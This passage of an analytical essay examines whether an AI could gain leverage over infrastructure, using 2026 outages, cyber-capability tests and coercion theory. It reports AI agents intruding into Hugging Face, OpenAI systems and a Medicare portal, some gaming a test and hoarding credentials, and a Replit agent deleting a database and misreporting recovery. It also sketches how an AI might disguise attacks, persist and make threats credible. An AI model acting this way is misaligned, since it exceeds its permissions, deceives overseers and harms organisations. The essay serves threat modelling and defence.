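These numbers do not apply directly to real infrastructure. The model has no repairs or backups, and it treats a node as useless once it loses contact with the main cluster, although a hospital cut off from the internet can still treat patients. It also requires every node to have a partner in the other network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later review with the same title, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other side. When the coupling is weak enough, the two networks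 behave more independently. The model also leaves out overload, which caused much of the damage in the largest outage of 2026. It is useful mainly as a warning that a system may survive many small failures and still be close to total failure.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide on 12 November 2026. The company published a preliminary report four days later and a final one on 20 November. Both describe a fault in the gateway, a large group of servers that receive users' connections and pass them on to email and other services.

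In July, Microsoft had changed the gateway's software to fix an earlier problem, and the change contained a defect that could freeze servers under certain loads. The new version ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, according to extracts from the preliminary report in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

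At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Microsoft's meeting and chat service, Teams, to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was offline at the time. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that Microsoft first attributed the offline capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, and later to routine installation of a new version. About 15 hours after the switch, traffic reached its North American peak and servers began to freeze. The traffic management software sent their users to the remaining servers, which then froze too. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes Microsoft describing a "cascading failure from server to server". In under two hours, more than 80 per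 cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. If users had kept sending requests at the same rate, each remaining server would have received about five times its usual load.

Microsoft had partitioned its network to contain such failures, but a separate fault stopped the partitions from working, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after users lost their email, to establish that servers were overloaded because so many others were unavailable, rather than because traffic had grown.

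Repair was slow partly because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Servers that came back online also met a backlog of requests and froze again, so engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to use, as El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats. In a memo, one executive called the response a "fog of war" because diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems. Teams was among the affected services, but its chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, so engineers could use them to coordinate the repair.

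The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 UTC on 13 November, and Microsoft declared the incident over early the next day. Teams' automatic switch between two gateways contributed to the overload, but Teams and the file services SharePoint and OneDrive later recovered sooner than email because they could move to the other gateway.

The outage reached more than 70 countries. In Britain it disrupted hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community services. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some hospitals cancelled operations or used paper records, and that urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer, were disrupted. Some British police forces could not receive crime reports online. Courts in Singapore and the Philippines reported problems, as did American police departments trying to process bail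 payments. These organisations relied on email for essential work. The hypothetical hospital group was assumed to make referrals by telephone if it lost email for a day, which now looks too optimistic.

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put total losses at about $7 billion. According to Financial Express (2026), the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million. The estimates can both be right because most outage losses are uninsured, but the $7 billion figure is a quick estimate, and total losses are very hard to measure.

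*Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that customers who ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers had no problem. Those servers use much the same product but not the same gateway, so counting all of Microsoft's email customers would overstate how many could fail together. Microsoft also extended the time its systems kept retrying delayed messages from 24 to 48 hours, and found no business messages permanently lost.

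### The US ground stop

A day after the Microsoft outage began, the FAA stopped nearly all departures in the United States. The cause was a fault in the L3Harris-operated network that carries radar data and radio communications between FAA sites.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the sequence of events to Congress on 1 December, as quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 21 October, a technician tried and failed to install a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was preventing the device from configuring itself. When he forced the installation through, the device flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line. Older equipment could not handle the traffic, which reached about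 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The disturbance at times affected primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Technicians restored stability by blocking El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed similar equipment a few weeks earlier. They also switched off broadcasting on about 60 other devices. The trouble began around 15:30 Eastern time, and flights resumed at 20:15.

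The companies involved still disagree about the cause. Bedford blamed a bad installation, while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, said the device had worked as configured. Installers had put in the same type of device at least 68 times before without trouble. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation.

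Reported flight cancellations range from about 9,000 to more than 18,000, mostly because the figures count different things. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations by all operators on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives the flight tracker FlightAware's figure of 9,132 for that day, which probably covers roughly the same airline flights. Reuters' figure of more than 18,000 covers disrupted flights over three days, although Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) presents it as cancellations.

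That Friday, 26,284 flights were due to leave US airports, according to figures from the aviation analytics firm Cirium in Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US*. Airlines therefore cancelled roughly a third of the day's flights. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not cause all of these cancellations, and nobody has published how many it did cause.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all landed safely. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and critical medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA grounded all other flights as a precaution, because controllers could no longer rely on their equipment. This was expensive for passengers and airlines, but it kept a communications failure from becoming a disaster.

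### Google Cloud, Amazon and CrowdStrike

The Google outage in London on 20 October 2026 started when a damaged underground cable cut the main power supply to a data centre that housed one of the three zones in Google's London region. Batteries took over as planned, but the emergency generators did not, because a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that switched between power sources, was misconfigured. The outage lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes and affected 38 Google services. It disrupted customers including HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Mail, courts and hospitals. The payments company Revolut had problems across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), even though the fault was in a single building in London.

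*AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that Amazon's outage of October 2025 lasted 15 hours. Amazon traced it to the software that automatically updates DNS records in its Northern Virginia region. A timing error left an empty record for DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services need. The database could still run, but other programs could not look up its address. The software could not fix the record, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

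Customers have limited protection against such failures. Coyer and Alafriz note that small firms have little power to negotiate better terms with Amazon, and that insurance often pays only after a waiting period. A long outage may therefore cost customers far more than it costs the provider.

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty security update of July 2024 after 78 minutes. By then, millions of Windows computers had installed it and were crashing at every startup, so many of them could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair those machines individually, which took days. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the often quoted cost of $5.4 billion. That figure covers only direct losses to US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide total must have been higher.

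| Outage | Cause | Duration | Reach and estimated cost | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 78 minutes to withdraw it, days to repair computers | About 8.5 million Windows computers; $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 firms alone | Macs, Linux computers and most Windows computers |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Empty DNS record | 15 hours | Customers and Amazon services that needed the Virginia region | Most services in other regions |
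| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Cable fault, then generators that did not take over | 6 hours 8 minutes | 38 services; banks, courts and hospitals | Google Cloud outside the London region |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Software defect, then overload | 23 hours 50 minutes | More than 70 countries; about $7 billion | Customers' own email servers, most Teams chats and meetings |
| US air traffic control, November 2026 | Flood of signals after an installation | 4 hours 45 minutes | 17 of 22 centres; 1.5 million passengers over three days | Some radio and radar, critical flights |

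### What accidents can show

These cases are strong evidence that essential services depend on automated systems and that many organisations depend on the same ones (premises 1 and 2). Hospitals cancelled operations because software from a company on another continent had a defect. The Microsoft and London outages show that a fault in one place can stop services in many others.

The outages are weaker evidence that people cannot find substitutes in time (premise 5). Most of the disruption lasted less than a day, which was typical of 2026. Financial Express lists outages of 12 to 22 hours at Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's data centres, mostly because of power or cooling problems. Most organisations that had to manage for a day did so by using telephones and paper and accepting delays. Almost none had to manage for a week, which would have been a harder test.

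Famous outages also make systems look more fragile than they are, because the news rarely covers failures that safeguards contain. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. A Microsoft executive said the component that failed in November had previously had only acceptable failures for roughly ten years, although this could equally mean that Microsoft had grown too used to them.

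None of these outages is evidence of leverage (premise 4). Investigators found no attack behind the failures of November 2026, and US officials said they had no evidence of a link between them. UA.News reports that social media users thought otherwise, partly because a rumour had predicted a global cyberattack for 17 November. By one tracker's count, the four largest cloud and network companies had 18 major outages between January and 10 November, so several failures in the same week are not very surprising.

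### How an attack would differ

An intruder could choose when to trigger a failure. The Microsoft outage required a hidden defect, missing capacity, redirected traffic and peak demand to coincide, which took more than three months to happen by chance. An intruder who knew about the defect could have waited for a busy day when some servers were offline, or perhaps redirected the traffic deliberately. An intruder could also choose the target, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues removed nodes at random, so their thresholds describe accidents better than attacks.

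An attacker can also repeat the damage after engineers repair it, whereas an accident is unlikely to recur once they remove its cause. The closest recent case of deliberate damage to a cloud provider came in March 2026, when drone strikes during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Further drone activity disrupted Amazon's facilities in the region weeks later. Both regions were still on the tracker's list of open incidents in November, and some data stored only there could not be recovered. Customers' main remedy was to move their work to Amazon data centres elsewhere. An AI with access only to software could not do the same damage as this military attack, but the case suggests that outages can last months rather than hours when someone destroys equipment and keeps attacking.

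An adversary could also obstruct repair. Microsoft's engineers needed three hours to understand their outage, even though nobody had tampered with their diagnostic data and their chat service still worked. An intruder able to alter the logs, read the chats or reinfect repaired servers would have made the work much harder. The FAA's technicians stabilised their network by blocking two sites, but a capable intruder might have prepared a third. Unreliable radar was enough to make the FAA stop departures, so an attacker would not have to disable air traffic control completely.

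But attacks provoke defences that accidents do not. Once people know there is an intruder, they cancel passwords, disconnect networks, call the police and warn other organisations. Disrupting a service also tends to reveal the access the attacker used, so the attacker may be able to use it only once. In the same week as the Microsoft and FAA failures, an intruder exploited a flaw in a product from the software company Optimizely and added malicious code to some customers' projects. EconoTimes reports that fewer than 5 per cent of Optimizely's customers were affected and that the code was gone the same day. One minor intrusion is little evidence about a far more capable attacker, but it shows defenders responding in a way that would be pointless after a faulty update.

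An AI might try to avoid this reaction by making an attack look like an accident. This could well work in the first hours, since officials did not know on 13 November what had caused the flood of signals, and the FBI joined the investigation. But a disguised attack gives the attacker no leverage, because to make a demand, the AI would have to reveal that someone controlled the system, and people would then start looking for a way to remove it.

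## What an AI could reach through software, connected devices and industrial controls

An AI could gain control of a system through granted or unauthorised access, the two routes in premise 3. An organisation knows what to withdraw if it granted the access, but it has to find an intruder before it can remove one.

### Permissions that people grant

Companies mostly use AI agents for programming and office work. A coding agent can typically change files, run commands and use outside tools, often with the login of the employee who started it. Such an agent can do damage without breaking into anything. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after the customer had told it to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

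Utilities have been more cautious. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, uses generative AI at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to search technical documents. Some industrial firms let AI operate equipment directly. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. It said a local controller checked that the system stayed within limits, and staff could take over at any time. In 2022, an AI system ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Each of these systems was built to control a single process, unlike agents that can take on new tasks when asked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now previewing a common specification for agents that operate physical devices, at first with some laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

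Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance, does not use AI to process claims and leaves final decisions to people, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*.

Regulators also require people to run or oversee electricity grids. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards are mandatory for the US grid, requires certified human operators at the desks where the grid is controlled in real time. The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply, and developers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Both rules still allow software to help operate the grid. For decades, conventional programs have adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds, and an AI may advise a certified operator who has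 little time to check the advice.

The handover of control that MIRI's essay predicts has therefore begun in offices but has hardly reached utility control rooms. However, an AI may be able to affect more than its formal permissions cover. For example, an agent that writes software for a water company can affect pumps it has no permission to operate if engineers install its code without noticing a fault.

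### One channel to many devices

The market research firm IoT Analytics put the number of connected devices worldwide at about 21 billion at the end of 2025. Failures in cars, electricity meters, medical devices and solar equipment would do more harm than failures in doorbells or loudspeakers. The manufacturer can often send commands or new software to all of its products through one channel. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023, it corrected them by sending a software update. An intruder in control of that channel could in principle have reached the same cars.

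The security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010) that meters with a remote off switch would let an attacker cut off the electricity to a country's homes without attacking a power station. By the spring of 2025, Great Britain had about 39 million smart and advanced meters.

Solar panels need inverters, which convert their current into the form the grid uses. In a 2025 report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV estimated that control of 3 gigawatts of solar capacity would be enough to cause serious trouble on the European grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over that amount. Three gigawatts is the capacity of 600,000 roofs at 5 kilowatts each. An attacker might be able to control that much by breaking into one manufacturer's servers instead of each home's system.

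In September 2025, the Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB formally warned operators of critical infrastructure about products, including inverters, cars and medical devices, that companies can administer from China. It argued that suppliers who can update equipment remotely can significantly influence how infrastructure runs. The agency was worried about a hostile government, but an AI that gained control of a supplier's update system would have the same influence.

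Manufacturers protect update channels with digital signatures, which let a device check that an update comes from its maker. Signatures stop outsiders from sending false updates, but they don't stop an intruder inside the company's release process or a mistake by the company itself, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update. Releasing an update to a few devices first limits the damage better, provided someone is watching those devices and the harm appears quickly.

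Some devices have no remote update channel. When Abbott corrected a security flaw in about 465,000 American pacemakers in 2017, patients had to visit a clinic for the update. Other devices keep working when their remote connection is lost. A Russian cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 cut the remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. In 2025, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, found that the Chinese maker of some of its buses could in theory stop them remotely, but that Ruter could disconnect the buses by removing a SIM card. Owners can protect such devices by disconnecting them, as long as they know about the connection and act before a harmful command arrives.

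### How industrial control differs from office computing

An industrial control system repeatedly measures a process and adjusts it. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller compares it with the target and starts or stops a pump. Operators watch many such loops through supervisory software known as SCADA. Industrial systems are in some respects easier targets than office networks. The equipment may stay in service for decades, owners are reluctant to stop production to install security updates, and many controllers carry out commands without verifying the sender.

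Industrial controls are harder targets because an intruder has to understand the physical process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on a review by the security firm Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, few of which reached machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants contained an error that made it delete itself, and its author had never finished the part meant to cause physical damage.

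This barrier is getting lower. Dragos, an industrial security firm, tracked 26 groups targeting industrial systems in its review of 2025. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that several government-linked groups had begun to study how particular plants work, so they would no longer have to guess what a command would do. Successful physical attacks are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

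Differences in equipment also hold attackers back. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘* reports that Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, told journalists in Japan that until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that each destructive attack had to be built for its target. Substations in Washington and Tokyo, for instance, used different equipment and communication methods. The date implies that this protection has since weakened.

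A well-designed plant also has safeguards that don't rely on the control system. Suppose the controller of a pressure vessel fails dangerously once in ten years, operators miss the problem one time in ten, a separate safety shutdown fails one time in a hundred, and so does a mechanical relief valve. If these failures are independent, the yearly probability of an explosion is:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶**

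An intruder who commands the controller and falsifies the operators' screens removes the first two factors, which leaves a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt. If the safety shutdown is on the same network and the intruder disables it too, only the valve remains, and the probability rises to 1 in 100. Software cannot change the valve's spring, but intruders can reach separate safety computers, as they did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Their tampering triggered a shutdown, which led investigators to discover them.

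That plant's safeguards prevented a disaster by stopping production. Safeguards such as relief valves protect the people near a plant much better than they protect the customers who need its products. This is a serious limitation when people depend on the plant, because an attacker seeking leverage may only want to stop production.

Network separation protects both by keeping office computers and the internet away from the controllers, but many operators have not put it in place. In August 2026, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency warned of active attacks on Siemens controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that the attackers found controllers through internet scans and used AI to write some of their tools. The agencies told owners to take the controllers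 off the internet. A month earlier, an attack had affected the industrial systems of 30 community water suppliers in Minnesota. Small suppliers like these may be easier to break into than a national grid, though each serves far fewer people.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can carry a cyberattack without help. An attack on one of its simulated company networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps from first exploration to complete takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

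Mythos Preview failed AISI's other exercise, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance, but no model had completed either exercise before 2026.

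Neither network had active defenders. The models also started with access to the network and lost nothing by setting off alarms. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. A model that finishes 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts succeeds at each step about 98 per cent of the time, if all the steps are equally hard. Now suppose that defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step and that they expel the intruder at once. The overall success rate becomes:

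**0.6 × 0.95³² = 0.12**

Even modest monitoring could therefore stop most attempts. But this assumes defenders react immediately, and people often take hours. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether the models could attack well-defended systems.

In a newer test on real industrial equipment, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had two advanced models attack an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory. It published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. The models were given the network's boundaries and general instructions, but no technical documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that they achieved all eight objectives. One run reached the industrial controls from the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes, and in another test a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The models also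 found that they could use a single supervisory gateway to command 14 devices while showing the operators false readings.

People had to approve every physical action and every use of a security flaw, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked some actions, and a local setting on a motor prevented one remote start. In other cases the models found a way around the obstacle. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results. Moving a robotic arm in a laboratory is also much easier than keeping control of a town's water supply. Still, the test makes it hard to argue that AI can attack office computers but not industrial ones.

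Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security firm Frenos ran 16,980 tests in which ten models analysed water and power systems on paper. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, but models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

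An attack in Mexico provides some evidence of how well such skills work outside a laboratory. Between December 2025 and February 2026, unidentified people used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government bodies, including the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attackers seem to have had no experience with industrial systems. Claude identified a system connected to the water controls as a possible target, but the attempt to enter it failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the models invented no new industrial attack techniques and mainly made known ones faster to use. The failed attempt suggests that getting into industrial controls was a real obstacle for people misusing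 these models, but they were older than the models in the later tests, so the obstacle may not last.

The ability to attack is also spreading beyond the companies that develop the best models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in cyber skills. A developer's safeguards can therefore delay misuse, but probably not for long.

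### AI agents inside real organisations

In 2026, AI agents entered real systems without permission, and nobody had directed them to those targets. In the cases below, the agents were doing tests or research for their developers and had weaker safeguards than public models.

| Systems entered | When | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | Credentials and several hundred database records at one; parts of two others' systems | Anthropic, in July |
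| OpenAI's own research systems | From May | Administrator control of a research cluster | One OpenAI team saw part of it in May; an alert on 19 July revealed more |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | Non-public files; no patient records, as far as OpenAI found | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July | Internal datasets, credentials and dozens of servers | Hugging Face, within days |

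The most extensive intrusion was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and to several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models that its users download. If the agents had altered those models, the damage could have spread to many other organisations, as it can with a faulty update.

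OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to agents trying to cheat on a very difficult security test. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for the evaluation organisation METR. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored. The investigators did not assess how much the agents had compromised, so the information on that comes from the two companies' own accounts.

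After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model recognised that its targets were real and stopped. Another recognised this but continued, and the third convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

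The Medicare agent's task, researching medical spending, was even more ordinary. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, and that staff first saw the email the next afternoon. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that there was no sign of a wider compromise, but that investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the agent.

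These cases strongly support part of premise 3, because agents broke into working organisations, including one with a security team and AI-assisted monitoring. They are weak evidence that an AI would seek leverage, because the agents were after test answers or health statistics and none made a demand. Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, but OpenAI called its agents' behaviour misaligned, and some of those agents had started to collect credentials and access that might be useful to other agents. An AI can therefore gain control over things people need as a side effect of another task, even if it has no plan to threaten anyone.

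### Slow adoption and AI in defence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make organisations cautious. They found that many of the systems that make consequential predictions about people still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They expect institutions to take decades to absorb AI, however quickly the models improve.

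The evidence on granted access mostly supports them. Grid operators must still be people, and Services Australia keeps AI away from claims. A high share of American hospitals use predictive AI, but many of those tools only advise staff. The chemical plant and Google's cooling are exceptions, but their owners introduced AI for narrow tasks and kept a way to take back control.

Slow adoption of AI does much less to prevent unauthorised access. An OpenAI agent got into Services Australia's Medicare portal despite the agency's caution about AI, and the Mexican water utility was a target whether or not it used AI. An attacker can start using a new model within days, while a utility may need years to replace a controller. Operators cautious enough to keep AI out of control rooms may also be slower to use it to defend them.

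Defenders benefit from AI where they can act quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used AI to find faults in its own research platform. At Hugging Face, AI helped to detect the intrusion and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

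Some sceptics think that developers exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments: Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, but GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many security tests. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it gives little reason to think the danger is smaller, since a second model has similar capabilities.

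AI probably helps defenders most with software like Firefox, whose developers can examine all the code and release a fix within days. It helps them less with a water company's old controllers, where a flaw may remain long after someone finds it. AI may therefore shift the balance toward defenders in some industries and toward attackers in others.

### From entry to lasting control

An AI would have lasting control of a system if it still determined how the system worked after the owners knew about it and tried to stop it. None of the agents in 2026 is known to have achieved this. Hugging Face repaired the flaws, cancelled the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access.

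OpenAI had more trouble with its own systems. Agents caused an outage in an internal software service on 4 July, and engineers rebuilt the service and withdrew the agents' credentials. On 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, agents regained internet access they were not supposed to have. The people handling the outage had not understood what the agents were doing, so they had cut off the access without fixing its cause. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs, which it could do because the agents ran on its own computers. An AI running on machines its opponents could not find or switch off would be much harder to remove.

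Rebuilding machines is slow, but it is safer than looking for each hidden route an intruder has left behind. If an intruder has ten independent routes back and the defenders find each with 90 per cent probability, the chance that at least one survives is:

**1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65**

Replacing everything removes the routes the defenders have missed, provided the replacement software is clean. Hospitals and utilities can rarely replace everything at once, because they have to keep providing care or water. But they can disconnect machines from the network and operate some of them locally, as engineers in Ukraine did by hand when a cyberattack cut off electricity in 2015.

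Secret access can last far longer than open control. OpenAI's agents first obtained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. They had that long partly because nobody had grasped how serious the problem was. An AI that made a demand would give up its secrecy and then have to keep control for as long as its threat required, perhaps a week, against people who were looking for it.

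Physical damage and encryption can both outlast an intruder's access. Repairs at the Israeli food producer took a week. Ransomware criminals can still demand payment after losing access, because they hold the key that would restore the data. An AI could copy that approach without keeping control of the systems it attacked.

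## How control of a system becomes pressure on people

An attacker can hurt people by encrypting records or stopping pumps, but that harm alone doesn't make anyone obey. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling worked out what else an attacker needs, mostly while thinking about nuclear weapons. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966).

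### What a threat needs

Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over. A thief can cut open a safe without the owner's help, but needs the owner to reveal the combination. An AI trying to get people to leave it switched on or give it more computing power also depends on their choice, so it has to give them a reason.

The target of a threat must first know what to do. An AI's demand not to be switched off is simple, because people comply by doing nothing. Schelling called threats meant to prevent an action deterrence. Threats that require action, which he called compellence, are usually harder to make work. They need a deadline and some agreement on how much compliance is enough, and the target has to give in visibly.

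The target must also believe that the attacker will carry out the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, observes that some threats are inherently persuasive and others are bound to look like bluffs. Nobody doubted that the British would fight an invasion of their own beaches, but they might have decided against going to war over Poland. According to the political scientist Slantchev, for a threat to be believed, carrying it out must be in the attacker's interest once the other side has refused.

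An AI that controls a hospital's prescribing system may find it hard to make a threat to shut the system down believable. If the managers refuse its demand, carrying out the threat would gain it nothing from them, and it would probably lose its access. It might still shut the system down to make its later threats to other hospitals more believable. It could also make the shutdown automatic, for example by setting the system to fail every midnight unless the AI sends a signal.

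People need assurance that giving in will end the danger, because if they expect the damage either way, they may as well refuse. Intruders find it hard to give that assurance. A hospital can't easily check that they have left its systems, and they could return next month with another demand.

### When yielding is the cheaper choice

A simple inequality combines these conditions. Let D be the damage the attacker threatens, r the chance that people suffer it after refusing, y the chance that they suffer it after yielding, and K the cost of what the attacker demands. Refusing then costs r × D on average, and yielding costs K plus y × D. Yielding is cheaper if:

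**K < (r − y) × D**

Suppose D is 100, r is 0.5 and y is 0.2. People who compare average losses will yield if the loss from meeting the demand is less than 30. If good substitutes reduce the damage to 20, that threshold falls to 6. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative and are not estimates for any real system.

| Situation | r | y | D | People yield if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
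| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 |
| Substitutes reduce the damage | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 6 |
| The threat looks like a bluff | 0.25 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 |
| Yielding offers little protection | 0.5 | 0.45 | 100 | 5 |
| Certain damage, completely reliable promise | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An attacker is weakened as much if people doubt its threat as if they doubt its promise to spare them when they comply, although discussions of AI takeover tend to focus on the damage. As the last row shows, people won't make a concession they consider worse than the threatened damage, even when the threat is perfectly credible. A threat to stop one hospital's prescriptions for a week might therefore extract a large payment, but no government would give up control of its army to prevent the stoppage.

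An attacker can partly get around this limit by asking for a little at a time, which Schelling discussed as salami tactics. In the starting case, people would accept a demand to give up 25. After five such demands, each acceptable when it came, they would have given up 125, more than the whole damage. People who expect this should count the later demands as part of K and refuse the first one.

The inequality leaves out some practical factors. People may refuse out of anger or principle, and they may overestimate the danger in the first hours of an attack, when they know least about it. They may also have a third option of removing the attacker.

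### Two ransoms and a refusal

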